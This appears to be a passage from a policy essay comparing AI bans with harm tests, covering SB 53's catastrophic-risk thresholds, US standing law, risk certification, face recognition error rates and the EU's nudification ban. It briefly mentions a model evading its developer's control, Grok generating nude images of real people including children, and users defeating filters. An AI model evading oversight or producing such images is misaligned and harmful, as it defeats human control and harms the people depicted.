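SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

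- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the governor negotiated amendments that changed it to match California's figures.

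The duties apply even if nobody has died. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will also require large developers to publish frameworks, and will allow 72 hours for incident reports. Each state's attorney general enforces its law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

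The triggers are therefore computing power and revenue, both proxies, and the harm figures mainly determine what a developer's plans must cover. Neither law makes developers liable for catastrophes. A developer can break SB 53 by failing to publish a framework, even if its model is harmless. If it complies in full and its model contributes to a disaster, SB 53 imposes no penalty for the deaths, though the victims' families could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

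The numerical thresholds matter more once something has happened, because one kind of reportable incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If a model helps someone make a chemical weapon that kills 30 people, the developer could argue that this falls short of the definition and need not be reported. The developer could not argue this if the deaths resulted from theft of the model or loss of control over it, because the law covers any number of deaths or injuries from those events. An automated fraud that takes $2,000 from each of a million people causes a total loss of $2 billion, but the fraud may not count as a "single incident".

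The causal standard is easier to meet than the numerical thresholds. A model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so a human attacker's involvement does not excuse the developer from planning for the harm. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is sensible for a chemistry textbook, but lawyers could argue at length over whether facts scattered across a hundred papers are "substantially similar" to a model's step-by-step answer.

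### Harms that victims cannot prove

A harm test that depends on private lawsuits works best if victims know what happened and have lost enough to make a case worthwhile. People harmed by AI often don't know what happened, or have each lost too little to sue. Several Rite Aid customers thought staff had stopped them because of racial profiling, and they couldn't see the match alert. A rejected job applicant sees only one rejection, and only someone with everybody's figures can see the gap between 45% and 60%. A pricing algorithm that overcharges five million customers by $2 each takes $10 million, but no customer loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

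Legislators can respond by setting an amount that each victim may claim without proving a loss. In the United States, whether this works depends on which court hears the case.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned software that might be considered a cruder version of Rite Aid's. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, flagged consumers whose first and last names matched those on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. After a car dealer saw such an alert and refused to sell him a car, Sergio Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people under a federal law that allows fixed damages. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only people who had suffered a concrete harm could sue in federal court. That included the 1,853 people whose misleading reports TransUnion had sent to businesses during the period in question. The other 6,332, about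 77% of the group, got nothing on this claim because TransUnion had not sent their false alerts to any business in that period.

The harm need not be physical or financial. The Court counted damage to reputation, disclosure of private information and intrusion on privacy as concrete harms, because courts have traditionally recognised similar injuries. But a risk that never materialised was not enough for damages. Even if Congress banned an AI practice by name and let anyone subject to it claim $1,000, people who could not show a concrete harm could not claim the money in federal court. Agencies do not face this obstacle, and state courts can set their own rules.

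Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Anyone "aggrieved" by a breach can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally, or their actual losses if these are greater. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued because an amusement park had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without that consent. She did not allege that anyone had misused it. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she did not have to, because the breach of her son's rights was enough for a claim.

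The two cases reached opposite results partly because the federal judges were interpreting the Constitution's limits on federal courts, while the Illinois judges were interpreting a word in a state statute. A drafter who wants people to be able to sue without injury should write a state law, enforceable in state courts, that explicitly says no injury is required, instead of leaving the meaning of "aggrieved" to a decade of litigation.

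If a law awards damages without proof of harm, the size of the award depends on how courts count violations. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, that a company breaks the law each time it scans a finger without consent. White Castle estimated that its liability to as many as 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion. The court acknowledged the concern about such sums and suggested that the legislature address it.

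In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same biometric data by the same company using the same method. With White Castle's numbers, the maximum fixed damages for collecting the fingerprints would be 9,500 × $5,000 = $47.5 million, less than 0.3% of the earlier estimate. The change reduced the damages, but employees still do not have to prove an injury. A rule that sets a fixed sum should say whether the sum is per person, per day or per use, a detail that would have saved Illinois a lot of trouble.

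### Stating acceptable risk as a number

Rules that apply before a system is in use cannot be based on harm it has already caused, so they depend on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level but gives no figure. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that none of the major frameworks in Europe, China or the United States defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or provides a way to verify it. They contrast this with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour.

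Even a numerical risk needs a careful definition, because a drafter can correctly give different figures depending on the event being measured. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a 40% chance of rain can mean different things depending on the event the forecaster has in mind. The same is true of a false match. If a camera wrongly flags one visit in 1,000, the risk is 0.1% per visit, but a customer who visits 100 times a year has a 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5% chance of at least one false match if the errors are independent. The errors probably are not independent, since a person who resembles someone on the watchlist will do so on every visit, so a few customers would suffer most of the errors.

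Levy and Perl propose a certificate in two stages. In the first, a public authority sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. In the second, engineers estimate the system's actual failure rate with a statistical method that does not need access to the inside of the model:

1. They take an input, such as a photograph of a road, and make many slightly altered copies.
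2. They run each copy through the model and record its confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer.
3. They check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and use the curve to estimate how often a random alteration would cause an error.
4. They repeat this for a random sample of inputs in a category, average the results and calculate a margin of error.

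The system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is below the authority's limit. This is attractive because politicians would have to make the value judgement openly, and engineers would only have to answer a technical question. At present, a provider often does both when it decides that its system's remaining risk is acceptable.

In tests on small aviation networks of about 300 neurons, where researchers could calculate the exact answer for comparison, the method's estimates were within 1% of the true probability. They took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of 1% is far larger than a limit of one in a billion. Shrinking the margin in the fourth step also requires many more inputs. The margin comes from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, and 95% confidence requires about 1.84 ÷ t² inputs, where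 t is the margin. A margin of one percentage point takes about 18,000 inputs, and a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million.

The certificate also has limits. The scores do not always fit a normal distribution, and Levy and Perl give the example of language models responding to text with random typing errors. The method also covers accidental failures but not deliberate attacks, so it could not certify that a frontier model would refuse to help a determined weapon-maker.

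A more basic problem is that "failure" here means a wrong answer caused by a small change in the input. For an automatic brake, that is close to harm, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian when the lighting changes may kill someone. It is not close to harm for software that sorts job applications, because a program that always rejects women, however their applications are worded, is extremely stable and could pass with an excellent score. To catch it, the authority would need a second measure that compares groups, such as the four-fifths ratio that the EEOC has been preparing to drop.

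## How to choose between a ban and a harm test

A ban is easier to apply than a harm test, but it stops people who were doing no harm. Economists and legal philosophers studied this choice decades before the first AI laws, and their work helps with most cases, though less with practices that people object to even when the software works.

### Settling the answer early or late

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts, with standards, whose content a judge or regulator settles afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and an instruction to drive safely is a standard. Rules usually take more work to create, because lawmakers have to find the right answer in advance. Standards usually take more work to follow and apply, because people have to guess what a judge will think and the judge then has to decide.

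The choice therefore depends heavily on how many similar cases there will be. Suppose a legislature had to spend $1 million to study a practice and draft a rule for it. Each case would then cost $500 to decide, compared with $3,000 under a standard. The rule would save $2,500 per case and recover the $1 million after 400 cases. Emotion recognition in call centres could easily reach that number, since one supplier may sell the same product to hundreds of employers. Cases in which an AI model helps someone build a weapon will hopefully never reach it, and they are unlikely to resemble each other.

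Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to behave as the law intends if they can easily find out how it applies to them. This favours bans only when they are clear. For example, an employer that wants to analyse its staff's chat messages cannot easily find out whether the EU's ban on emotion recognition covers that analysis.

A rule settled in advance need not be simple, and Kaplow treats the two questions separately. The EU's ban on live face recognition by police has a list of exceptions and an authorisation procedure, all of which legislators settled beforehand. When people complain that bans are crude, they are often objecting to short bans, and a legislature that takes the time can write a longer one. A harm test can also be a rule in Kaplow's sense, with its content settled in advance. California's figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries leaves a judge much less to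 decide than the word "substantial" does.

### Controlling the risk or charging for the harm

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, asked whether the state should regulate a dangerous activity in advance or make people pay for the harm afterwards. He identified four factors:

- Companies often know more than a regulator about the risks of what they do, which favours making them pay afterwards.
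- Some companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, which favours regulation.
- Some would never face a lawsuit for the harm, which also favours regulation.
- Both systems cost money to run. Courts deal only with harm that has happened, while a regulator has to check careful companies too, so this factor usually favours liability.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), combines the second and third factors in a formula. A company that knows its own risks will take the precautions that would make sense if the harm were q × min(h, y), where h is the real harm, y is what the company owns and q is the chance that someone sues. For example, a company that could cause $40 million of harm, owns $10 million and has a 25% chance of being sued will act as if the harm were 0.25 × $10 million = $2.5 million, a sixteenth of the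 real figure.

The third factor weakens the case for liability for many AI harms. Shavell gives the examples of health and environmental damage, which victims may struggle to trace to its source, or which may be spread thinly over many people. A rejected job applicant has the same trouble tracing the rejection to a screening program. The first factor also supports liability less than it seems to, because the company using an AI system may not understand it. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested its software's accuracy before installing it. If so, Rite Aid hardly had the superior knowledge that the argument for liability assumes. In an extension of Shavell's model, the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't, and regulation can correct companies that underestimate the danger.

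In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard to suit the average company. Safer companies then have to do too much, and more dangerous ones do too little. A ban is the extreme case of a uniform standard, because even a careful company can comply only by stopping the practice.

But these arguments are mainly about timing, so they can support a harm test applied in advance as well as a ban. Shavell found that using regulation and liability together is often better than using either alone.

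### Why general rules catch the wrong cases

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) explains that better drafting cannot fully remove the misfit between a rule and its purpose, because every rule generalises. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive carefully and plenty of adults don't. If police let the careful fifteen-year-olds drive, the age limit would become a rule of thumb. For Schauer, a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it even where it fails to serve its purpose. Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when written can fail later in a situation nobody imagined.

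Officials can more easily correct a ban that covers too much than one that covers too little. If a restaurant has a sign that says "No dogs allowed", a waiter who admits a guide dog assumes less authority than one who uses the sign to throw out a bear. Schauer adds that this difference may depend on which mistake by officials one fears more. Regulators seem more willing to make exceptions to a ban than to extend it. The European Commission has read the emotion recognition ban as allowing a call centre to use the software for staff training, but it has not extended the ban on scraping faces to cover voices. Drafters should perhaps worry more about gaps than about excess, since officials can quietly decline to enforce a ban that goes too far. However, the people the ban protects may not agree that it went too far.

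In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer describes a trade-off between two kinds of error. Giving officials more freedom to fit the decision to the case reduces over-inclusion and under-inclusion, but it gives them more chances to make mistakes of their own. He also sees rules as a way of distributing power. A ban leaves the decision with the legislature that passed it, while a harm test gives it to whoever is in office when the case comes up. For example, the FTC reversed its position on Rytr's review-writing tool after the commissioners changed, though the facts had not. Someone who distrusts future officials more than present legislators has a reason to prefer a ban, whatever the practice.

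### A worked example

Suppose shops want to use some AI tool. A harmful use costs society 30 and a harmless use brings a benefit of 20, in whatever units the reader likes. Judging whether a use is harmful costs 3, and judges get the answer wrong 20% of the time, whichever answer is right. Let p be the share of uses that are harmful. We can then compare each kind of rule with having no rule at all:

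- A ban stops every use. It avoids all the harm and loses all the benefit, so its value per use is 30p − 20(1 − p) = 50p − 20.
- A harm test stops 80% of harmful uses and, by mistake, 20% of harmless ones. Its value per use is 0.8 × 30p − 0.2 × 20(1 − p) − 3 = 28p − 7.

If half of all uses are harmful, the ban is worth 5 and the test is worth 7. If 80% are harmful, the ban is worth 20 and the test is worth 15.4. The two are equal when 13/22 of uses, or about 59%, are harmful, and above that the ban does better. Below 25%, neither is worth having, because the cost of judging and the mistakes outweigh the harm prevented.

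Between 0.40 and 0.59, the ban is better than nothing but worse than the test. Campaigners and their opponents could easily argue here without addressing each other's point, because it is true both that the ban does more good than harm and that it is the wrong choice.

Compared with a harm test, a ban avoids the harm that judges would have missed and the cost of judging, but it loses the benefits of the harmless uses that judges would have allowed. As judges get worse, they miss more harm and allow fewer harmless uses, so the case for a ban gets stronger.

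| Judges' error rate | No rule is best if p is | The test is best if p is | The ban is best if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.85 | above 0.85 |
| 10% | below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.71 | above 0.71 |
| 20% | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.59 | above 0.59 |
| 30% | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.48 | above 0.48 |
| 40% | below 0.40 | never | above 0.40 |

The test is no longer the best choice for any p once judges are wrong more than 37.5% of the time. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so a test can be worse than a ban or no rule even when judges have some skill. Better evidence could reduce errors enough to make the test the best choice again for some values of p. For example, a duty to keep records might move a regulator up a row or two in the table.

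The best choice also depends on the costs of a harmful use and of judging a case. If a harmful use costs 100 instead of 30, the ban is best above p = 0.36. If judging a case costs more than 7.2 instead of 3, the test is never the best choice, even with judges who are right 80% of the time.

The burden of proof also changes the result. Suppose the authority has to prove harm, and judges therefore miss 30% of harmful uses but wrongly stop only 10% of harmless ones. The ban is then best above p = 0.56. If the company instead has to prove that its use is harmless, and the two error rates swap, the ban is best only above p = 0.65. A harm test that puts the burden on the company achieves part of what a ban would, so a legislator who cannot get a ban through might consider asking for such a test.

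The example assumes that a judge sees every use before any harm happens, but a court usually sees only the cases that somebody complains about. It also ignores companies that behave better because they fear the test, and companies that break the ban. Above all, nobody knows p for most AI practices. Rite Aid's records were so poor that even the company could not have calculated its own p. The calculation is more useful for finding out why two people disagree. They may both think that most uses are harmful, for example, but one has more faith in judges.

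### When the objection is to the practice itself

The example treats scanning a shopper and correctly ignoring them as harmless. Many opponents of face recognition would reject that assumption, whatever the arithmetic showed. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), the philosopher Selinger and the law professor Hartzog argue that problems would remain even if the software were 100% accurate. They argue that accuracy might make it more dangerous, because those in power would want to use it more often. *Facial Recognition Technology*, a guide by the campaign group the Algorithmic Justice League, also describes the risks to civil liberties as growing with accuracy.

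One of these risks is that people who fear ending up on a government watchlist may stay away from a demonstration or a place of worship. No one has misidentified or arrested them, so they have no injury to take to court, and a harm test would probably never count them. Selinger and Hartzog cite a report that police used face recognition to find and arrest people protesting over the death of Freddie Gray in police custody. They also quote Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false match, as saying he would object even to accurate software: "I don't want my daughters' faces to be part of some government database." These examples show that the fear exists and has some basis, but not how many people stay home because of it.

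Another objection concerns dignity. Selinger and Hartzog worry that the state will stop presuming people innocent and start treating them as risk profiles. Kaplan (2023), in *To be a face in the crowd*, points out that face recognition removes people's anonymity under video surveillance, and that whoever holds the data can combine it into a detailed psychological profile. Someone who walks past a camera becomes part of a search without being suspected of anything. Those who search are usually the stronger party, such as employers, landlords and police, according to written testimony to the House Oversight Committee.

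Asking for consent does not solve this. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019), Selinger and Hartzog argue that people cannot understand the risks well enough to agree to them, and that individual consent does not protect shared interests. If most people in a town agree to face recognition, the few who refuse will still find it hard to go anywhere unrecognised.

Any rule with a threshold also has trouble with small intrusions. Privacy law uses social norms to decide what counts as a violation, but people get used to being watched, according to *Privacy Nicks* (2024). Each new doorbell camera or pair of smart glasses takes away too little privacy to count as a violation, and makes the next one seem normal. A harm test applied to one device at a time will pass all of them. A drafter could reduce the problem by applying the test to the whole network of cameras, but someone would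 then have to decide how much watching is too much.

The choice depends a great deal on whether these objections are about the size of the harm or about something that no benefit can outweigh. If every use does some harm, then p is 1, but to justify a ban the harm still has to be larger than the benefit of the same use. A legislator who accepts this version has to compare protesters' fear with benefits such as the recovery of missing children. Under the other version, some treatment is wrong whatever good it does for other people, so no comparison is needed. That is a much stronger argument for a ban, but it is hard to reconcile with exceptions. The EU lets police use live face recognition to look for certain victims, so its legislators evidently thought that a large enough benefit could justify it.

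Selinger and Hartzog conclude that there is no future in which we are "on whole, better off" with the technology. This is a claim about the balance of good and bad, so evidence could count against it, though they sometimes sound as if they hold the stronger view.

### Harms that come too late to punish

A penalty after the event does little good if the harm is permanent or too large for anyone to pay for. If a harmful use in the worked example cost 10,000 instead of 30, and everything else stayed the same, the ban would be best when more than about 1 use in 155 was harmful. The judges' 20% error rate would still let through a fifth of harmful uses, which was tolerable when each cost 30 but would not be at 10,000.

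The precautionary argument for bans is that even a tiny probability of a bad enough outcome justifies a ban. It applies most naturally to things like help with making weapons. Its weakness is that it can justify banning almost anything, because we can usually imagine a bad enough outcome, and the people who estimate its probability are often guessing. A ban can also give up very large benefits. Banning AI systems that design dangerous viruses would sacrifice little, but banning all AI systems that design proteins might block medicines that would save many lives.

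In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues that even harmless uses of face recognition get people accustomed to it and start a slide towards mass surveillance that only a ban can stop. He uses "obscurity" to mean the ordinary protection of being hard to find or recognise. Faces are unusually easy to exploit because a camera can capture them in bulk, at a distance and without anyone's cooperation. Selinger and Hartzog note that the FBI could search about 640 million photographs but had only 145 million fingerprint records.

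Slippery slope arguments deserve some suspicion. Millions of people were already unlocking their phones with their faces when San Francisco passed its ban, so getting used to one use does not make it impossible to forbid another. But Hartzog does describe a mechanism. If courts protect only the privacy that people expect, and people expect less each year, legal protection will shrink without anyone voting for it. A legislature could respond by writing down what it protects rather than relying on expectations, which wouldn't necessarily require a ban.

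### The case against bans

The most obvious objection to bans is that they forbid useful things. During the San Francisco debate, some people argued that face recognition could help to clear the innocent (VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, 2019). Hartzog and Selinger, in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, recognise the appeal of using it to find missing people and make schools safe. But they think these benefits lure people into accepting the technology, which they call "a menace disguised as a gift".

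Rick Smith, the chief executive of Axon, which sells body cameras and Tasers to police, has defended regulated use of face recognition. Some police forces abuse batons and guns, he said, but it is "too blunt" to write a tool off because someone might misuse it, and people should look at the benefits and the risks. Smith has an obvious commercial interest, but his argument is reasonable, and most countries do let police carry weapons under rules. However, rules on use are harder to enforce for face recognition than for batons, because someone hit with a baton knows about it, while a person whose face police have searched for probably never finds out. *Law Enforcement's Pairing of Facial Recognition Technology with Body-Worn Cameras Escalates Privacy Concerns*, the essay that quotes him, adds that governments and police may not want to examine the risks very hard.

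Governments can ban a technology that already exists, so its existence is a worse argument against bans. Selinger and Hartzog quote a RAND commentary's claim that the genie "is not going back in the bottle", and answer it by listing thirteen American cities that had banned government use of the technology by August 2020. Whether those bans changed what police did is a separate question.

Herbosch makes a more academic case for regulated use in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, although he criticizes the EU's whole approach and not just its bans. He argues that both sweeping value-driven laws and a freeze on regulation tend to produce rules that catch too much or too little. He prefers to add narrow duties, such as documentation and clear accountability, to existing law on liability and discrimination. At Rite Aid, better records might have exposed the false matches years earlier. But these duties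 do not help someone who objects even to accurate scanning, because a company could document that perfectly.

Bans also commit lawmakers to a judgement made on early evidence. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. If the legislature in the worked example passes a ban because it believes p is 0.7, but p is really 0.3, the ban is worth −5 per use and the test would have been worth 1.4, a loss of 6.4. If it makes the opposite mistake and chooses the test when p is really 0.7, it loses only 2.4 per use. A ban also makes the mistake harder to discover, because it leaves no lawful uses to study. A temporary ban, the main alternative in the 2019 debate, forces lawmakers to reconsider, but they will have learned little unless someone was allowed to run trials.

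Allowing a practice, like banning it, can lock in a judgement, because companies build databases and sign contracts that make a later ban expensive. Whether a mistaken ban or a mistaken permission is easier to undo depends on the practice. A council can repeal a ban in an evening, but nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy of the three billion images of faces that Clearview AI had scraped from the internet by 2020. I think this is the best argument for banning untargeted scraping early, before there is much evidence of harm. The argument is much weaker for emotion recognition at work, since an employer can switch the software off and leave little behind.

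### A checklist

No single row of this table decides the matter, except perhaps the fifth for someone who believes that no benefit could justify the practice.

| Question | A ban is more suitable if | A harm test is more suitable if |
|---|---|---|
| How many uses do harm? | Most of them | A minority, but enough to be worth judging |
| Can judges recognise the harmful uses? | Rarely, or only at great expense | Usually, at a reasonable cost |
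| How many cases will there be? | Many, and much alike | Few, or very different from each other |
| Would the victims know, and could the company pay? | No, and predicting harm in advance is unreliable | Yes |
| Would the objection remain if the software worked perfectly? | Yes | No |
| Which mistake is harder to undo? | Allowing the practice | Forbidding it |

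## How to check whether a rule survives new AI capabilities

A rule that fits today's AI may fit later systems badly. Face recognition has become far more accurate since the first cities banned it, a chatbot exposed the public to a harm that the EU's list of bans had missed, and a numerical threshold written into law can become outdated within a few years. Before choosing between a ban and a harm test, a drafter should therefore check whether the practice is getting safer, whether the same harm could arise in a way the rule does not list, and whether any measurement in the rule will keep tracking the harm.

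### Does the practice become safer?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software by searching for photographs in large databases that the developers have not seen. The software can miss someone who is in the database, or it can report a match for someone who is not, which is a false positive. The true-positive rate is the share of people in the database whom the software finds.

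In 2018, the best facial recognition software missed about 0.2% of the people it should have found. Machine Design's *Facial Recognition Software Improves* reports a 20-fold improvement since 2014, which implies a miss rate of about 4% in 2014. At least 28 developers had overtaken the best software of late 2013. By 2019, the lowest miss rate was approaching 0.1% in a database of 12 million people with good portraits, and NIST attributed most of the remaining misses to ageing, facial injury and poor images.

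The published figures since then look flat, but they don't all measure the same thing. The 2019 figure counts a search as a success if the right person comes top of the list, however weak the match. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in July 2024 software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people while producing false positives in only 1 search in 1,000, which is a harder task. In August 2026 the French supplier Idemia said it had cut its errors on a test involving visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry (Security World Market, *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*).

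These gains make false matches a weaker reason to support San Francisco's ban each year, but they strengthen the case for it if, as Selinger and Hartzog argue, accurate software is more dangerous. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people a day at a railway station, none of them on the watchlist. If 1 search in 1,000 produces a false match, the police get 100 false alarms a day. If the software makes a tenth as many false matches, they get 10. But the cameras still scan 100,000 people, and the police can now follow any of them more reliably.

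Better test scores weaken the accuracy argument less than they appear to. NIST tests prototypes that developers choose to submit, often on fairly good photographs, while a shop may be running old software on images from a ceiling camera. Operators also choose the score at which the software reports a match. With a lower cut-off, the software finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones, so a legislator who wants an accuracy requirement, such as the one in Virginia's law on police use, should limit both missed matches and false matches.

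#### Gaps between groups

False positives are also more common for some groups than others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test on men and women born in four regions, using region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. With one algorithm, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as common for West African women. With another, no group's rate was more than 3 times that of East European women. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which software a police force or shop buys.

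NIST warns that these ratios do not carry over to other databases, because a group with more people in the database has more chances of a false match. The test database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If false positives rise in proportion to those numbers, and mostly involve people of the same sex and region, the ratio for East Asian women falls from 200 to about 60 and the ratio for West African women rises from 19 to about 50. This rough correction suggests that the raw figures make the software look much better for West African women than it is. The gaps have not closed since, at least in the simpler task of checking whether two photographs show the same person, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

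A legislature could respond by requiring similar error rates for all groups, but it would then have to choose how to measure similarity. NIST reports two measures. One divides the highest group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For both, a lower number is fairer. These invented results, in false positives per 10,000 searches, show how they can disagree:

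| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Highest ÷ geometric mean | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software A | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| Software B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 2.8 | 0.32 |

Software A is less fair than software B if we divide by the geometric mean, but fairer by the Gini coefficient. Most people would probably object more to B, where one group has four times as many false matches as everybody else, than to A, where one group has fewer. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports research that found no single measure of fairness reliable. A rule that said only "no significant demographic bias" would let a supplier quote whichever measure made its product look fairest.

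The harm test has held up better for preventing false matches, because it allows accurate systems and still applies to a shop with bad software. The ban has held up better for limiting surveillance. A council that passes a ban should state its reason in the text, so that a later council can tell whether better software is an argument for repeal. If the reason is error, the ban could expire after a few years unless the council renews it.

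### Does the same harm arrive by an unlisted route?

None of the AI Act's first eight bans, which took effect in February 2025, covered software that makes sexual images of real people. In early 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including children, causing an international outcry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

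The EU could respond quickly because it was already amending the Act. The European Commission had proposed changes in November 2025, mainly to delay and simplify the rules, and its draft contained no ban on nudification. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added one during negotiations because of public outrage (Linklaters, *Omnibus Agreement*, 2026). They reached a deal on 7 May 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*). The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

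The ban came less than a year after the scandal, which is fast for the EU. Much of the speed was luck, because a suitable bill was already in progress. Otherwise, the Commission would have had to propose one.

#### Why a simple ban would not work

A ban on any AI system able to produce such images would have threatened ordinary image generators, because one that can draw a person on a beach can probably draw the same person without clothes. In recital 12 of the amending regulation, the European Union rules this out, stating that its ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images.

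They could also have banned only apps designed to undress people in images. That rule would be clear and easy to enforce, but it would miss the case that caused the outcry, because Grok is a general-purpose assistant. Any provider could say its product was meant for something else.

The legislators combined a ban on the purpose with a duty of care. Article 5(1)(ba) names the output: realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) does the same for child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law gives someone a right to produce it, as it may for police investigators or for people testing a system's safeguards. Article 5(1a) then limits who is in breach. A provider may not put a system on the market or into service if either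 of these is true:

- Producing the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that a user can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that has come to light.

A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Under Article 5(1b), an edit to an image of an adult does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. For example, brightening an existing intimate photograph of an adult is outside the ban.

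Here is how the text would probably apply to some typical cases.

| Case | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| An app made for undressing people in photographs, with no check on consent | In breach | In breach if the person has not consented |
| A chatbot that undresses people on request and has no filters | In breach | In breach if that was the purpose |
| A chatbot with up-to-date filters, which one user defeats with an elaborate trick | Not in breach if the provider corrects the problem | In breach |
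| An image model that produces nudity only after someone retrains it | Probably not in breach, since retraining is a significant modification | In breach if that was the purpose |
| An image editor with poor filters, which an agency uses for holiday adverts | Possibly in breach | Not in breach |

The last column matters less than it seems because the Act exempts purely personal use. A teenager who uses a chatbot to make a fake nude image of a classmate may therefore not count as a deployer. Criminal law may cover the teenager, but the AI Act mostly works here by regulating the provider.

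#### The objection that the ban is vague

The ban is a rule in Kaplow's sense for a dedicated app, because its content is settled in advance, but a standard for a general-purpose system, because someone has to judge afterwards whether the safeguards were good enough. That is a lot to leave to later judgment when a breach carries the Act's highest fines, although the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, rather than the higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

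The text does not make clear how effective safeguards must be. Article 5(1a) requires them to "reliably prevent" the material. Recital 12 is more lenient and treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Suppose users of a popular image generator try to produce the material a million times in a month, and the filters stop 99.9% of attempts but let 1,000 through. An authority could conclude that the provider had greatly reduced the likelihood, or that it had not reliably prevented the material.

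Companies have had little help with this so far. When the ban started, the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines that runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Providers thus had to comply for at least five weeks before final guidelines could exist. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework, The Brussels Times reported.

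The uncertainty is worst for developers who release models that anyone can download. They cannot see what people do with the copies, whereas a company that runs its own website can watch for misuse and block it. Under Recital 12, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on the release strategy. This helps the developer but leaves open how much it must do before release. A developer could well decide that it is safest not to release the model in Europe.

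Still, the vagueness should keep the ban useful. Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse, but these are only examples. If the legislators had made a fixed list compulsory, a provider could have installed everything on it and done nothing more, even after people learned to get round the filters. Because the standard refers to the state of the art, providers have to do more as safeguards improve, without any new vote. In Recital 14, the legislators also cite the flexible limit to "reasonable and adequate" measures as one reason why the ban is a justified and proportionate restriction on business and expression.

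An authority can enforce any part of the ban without finding a victim. It could test a chatbot with photographs of consenting volunteers, without giving the system a record of their consent, and check what it produces. That makes the ban easier to enforce than the manipulation ban, though both require difficult judgements.

#### What is still outside the ban

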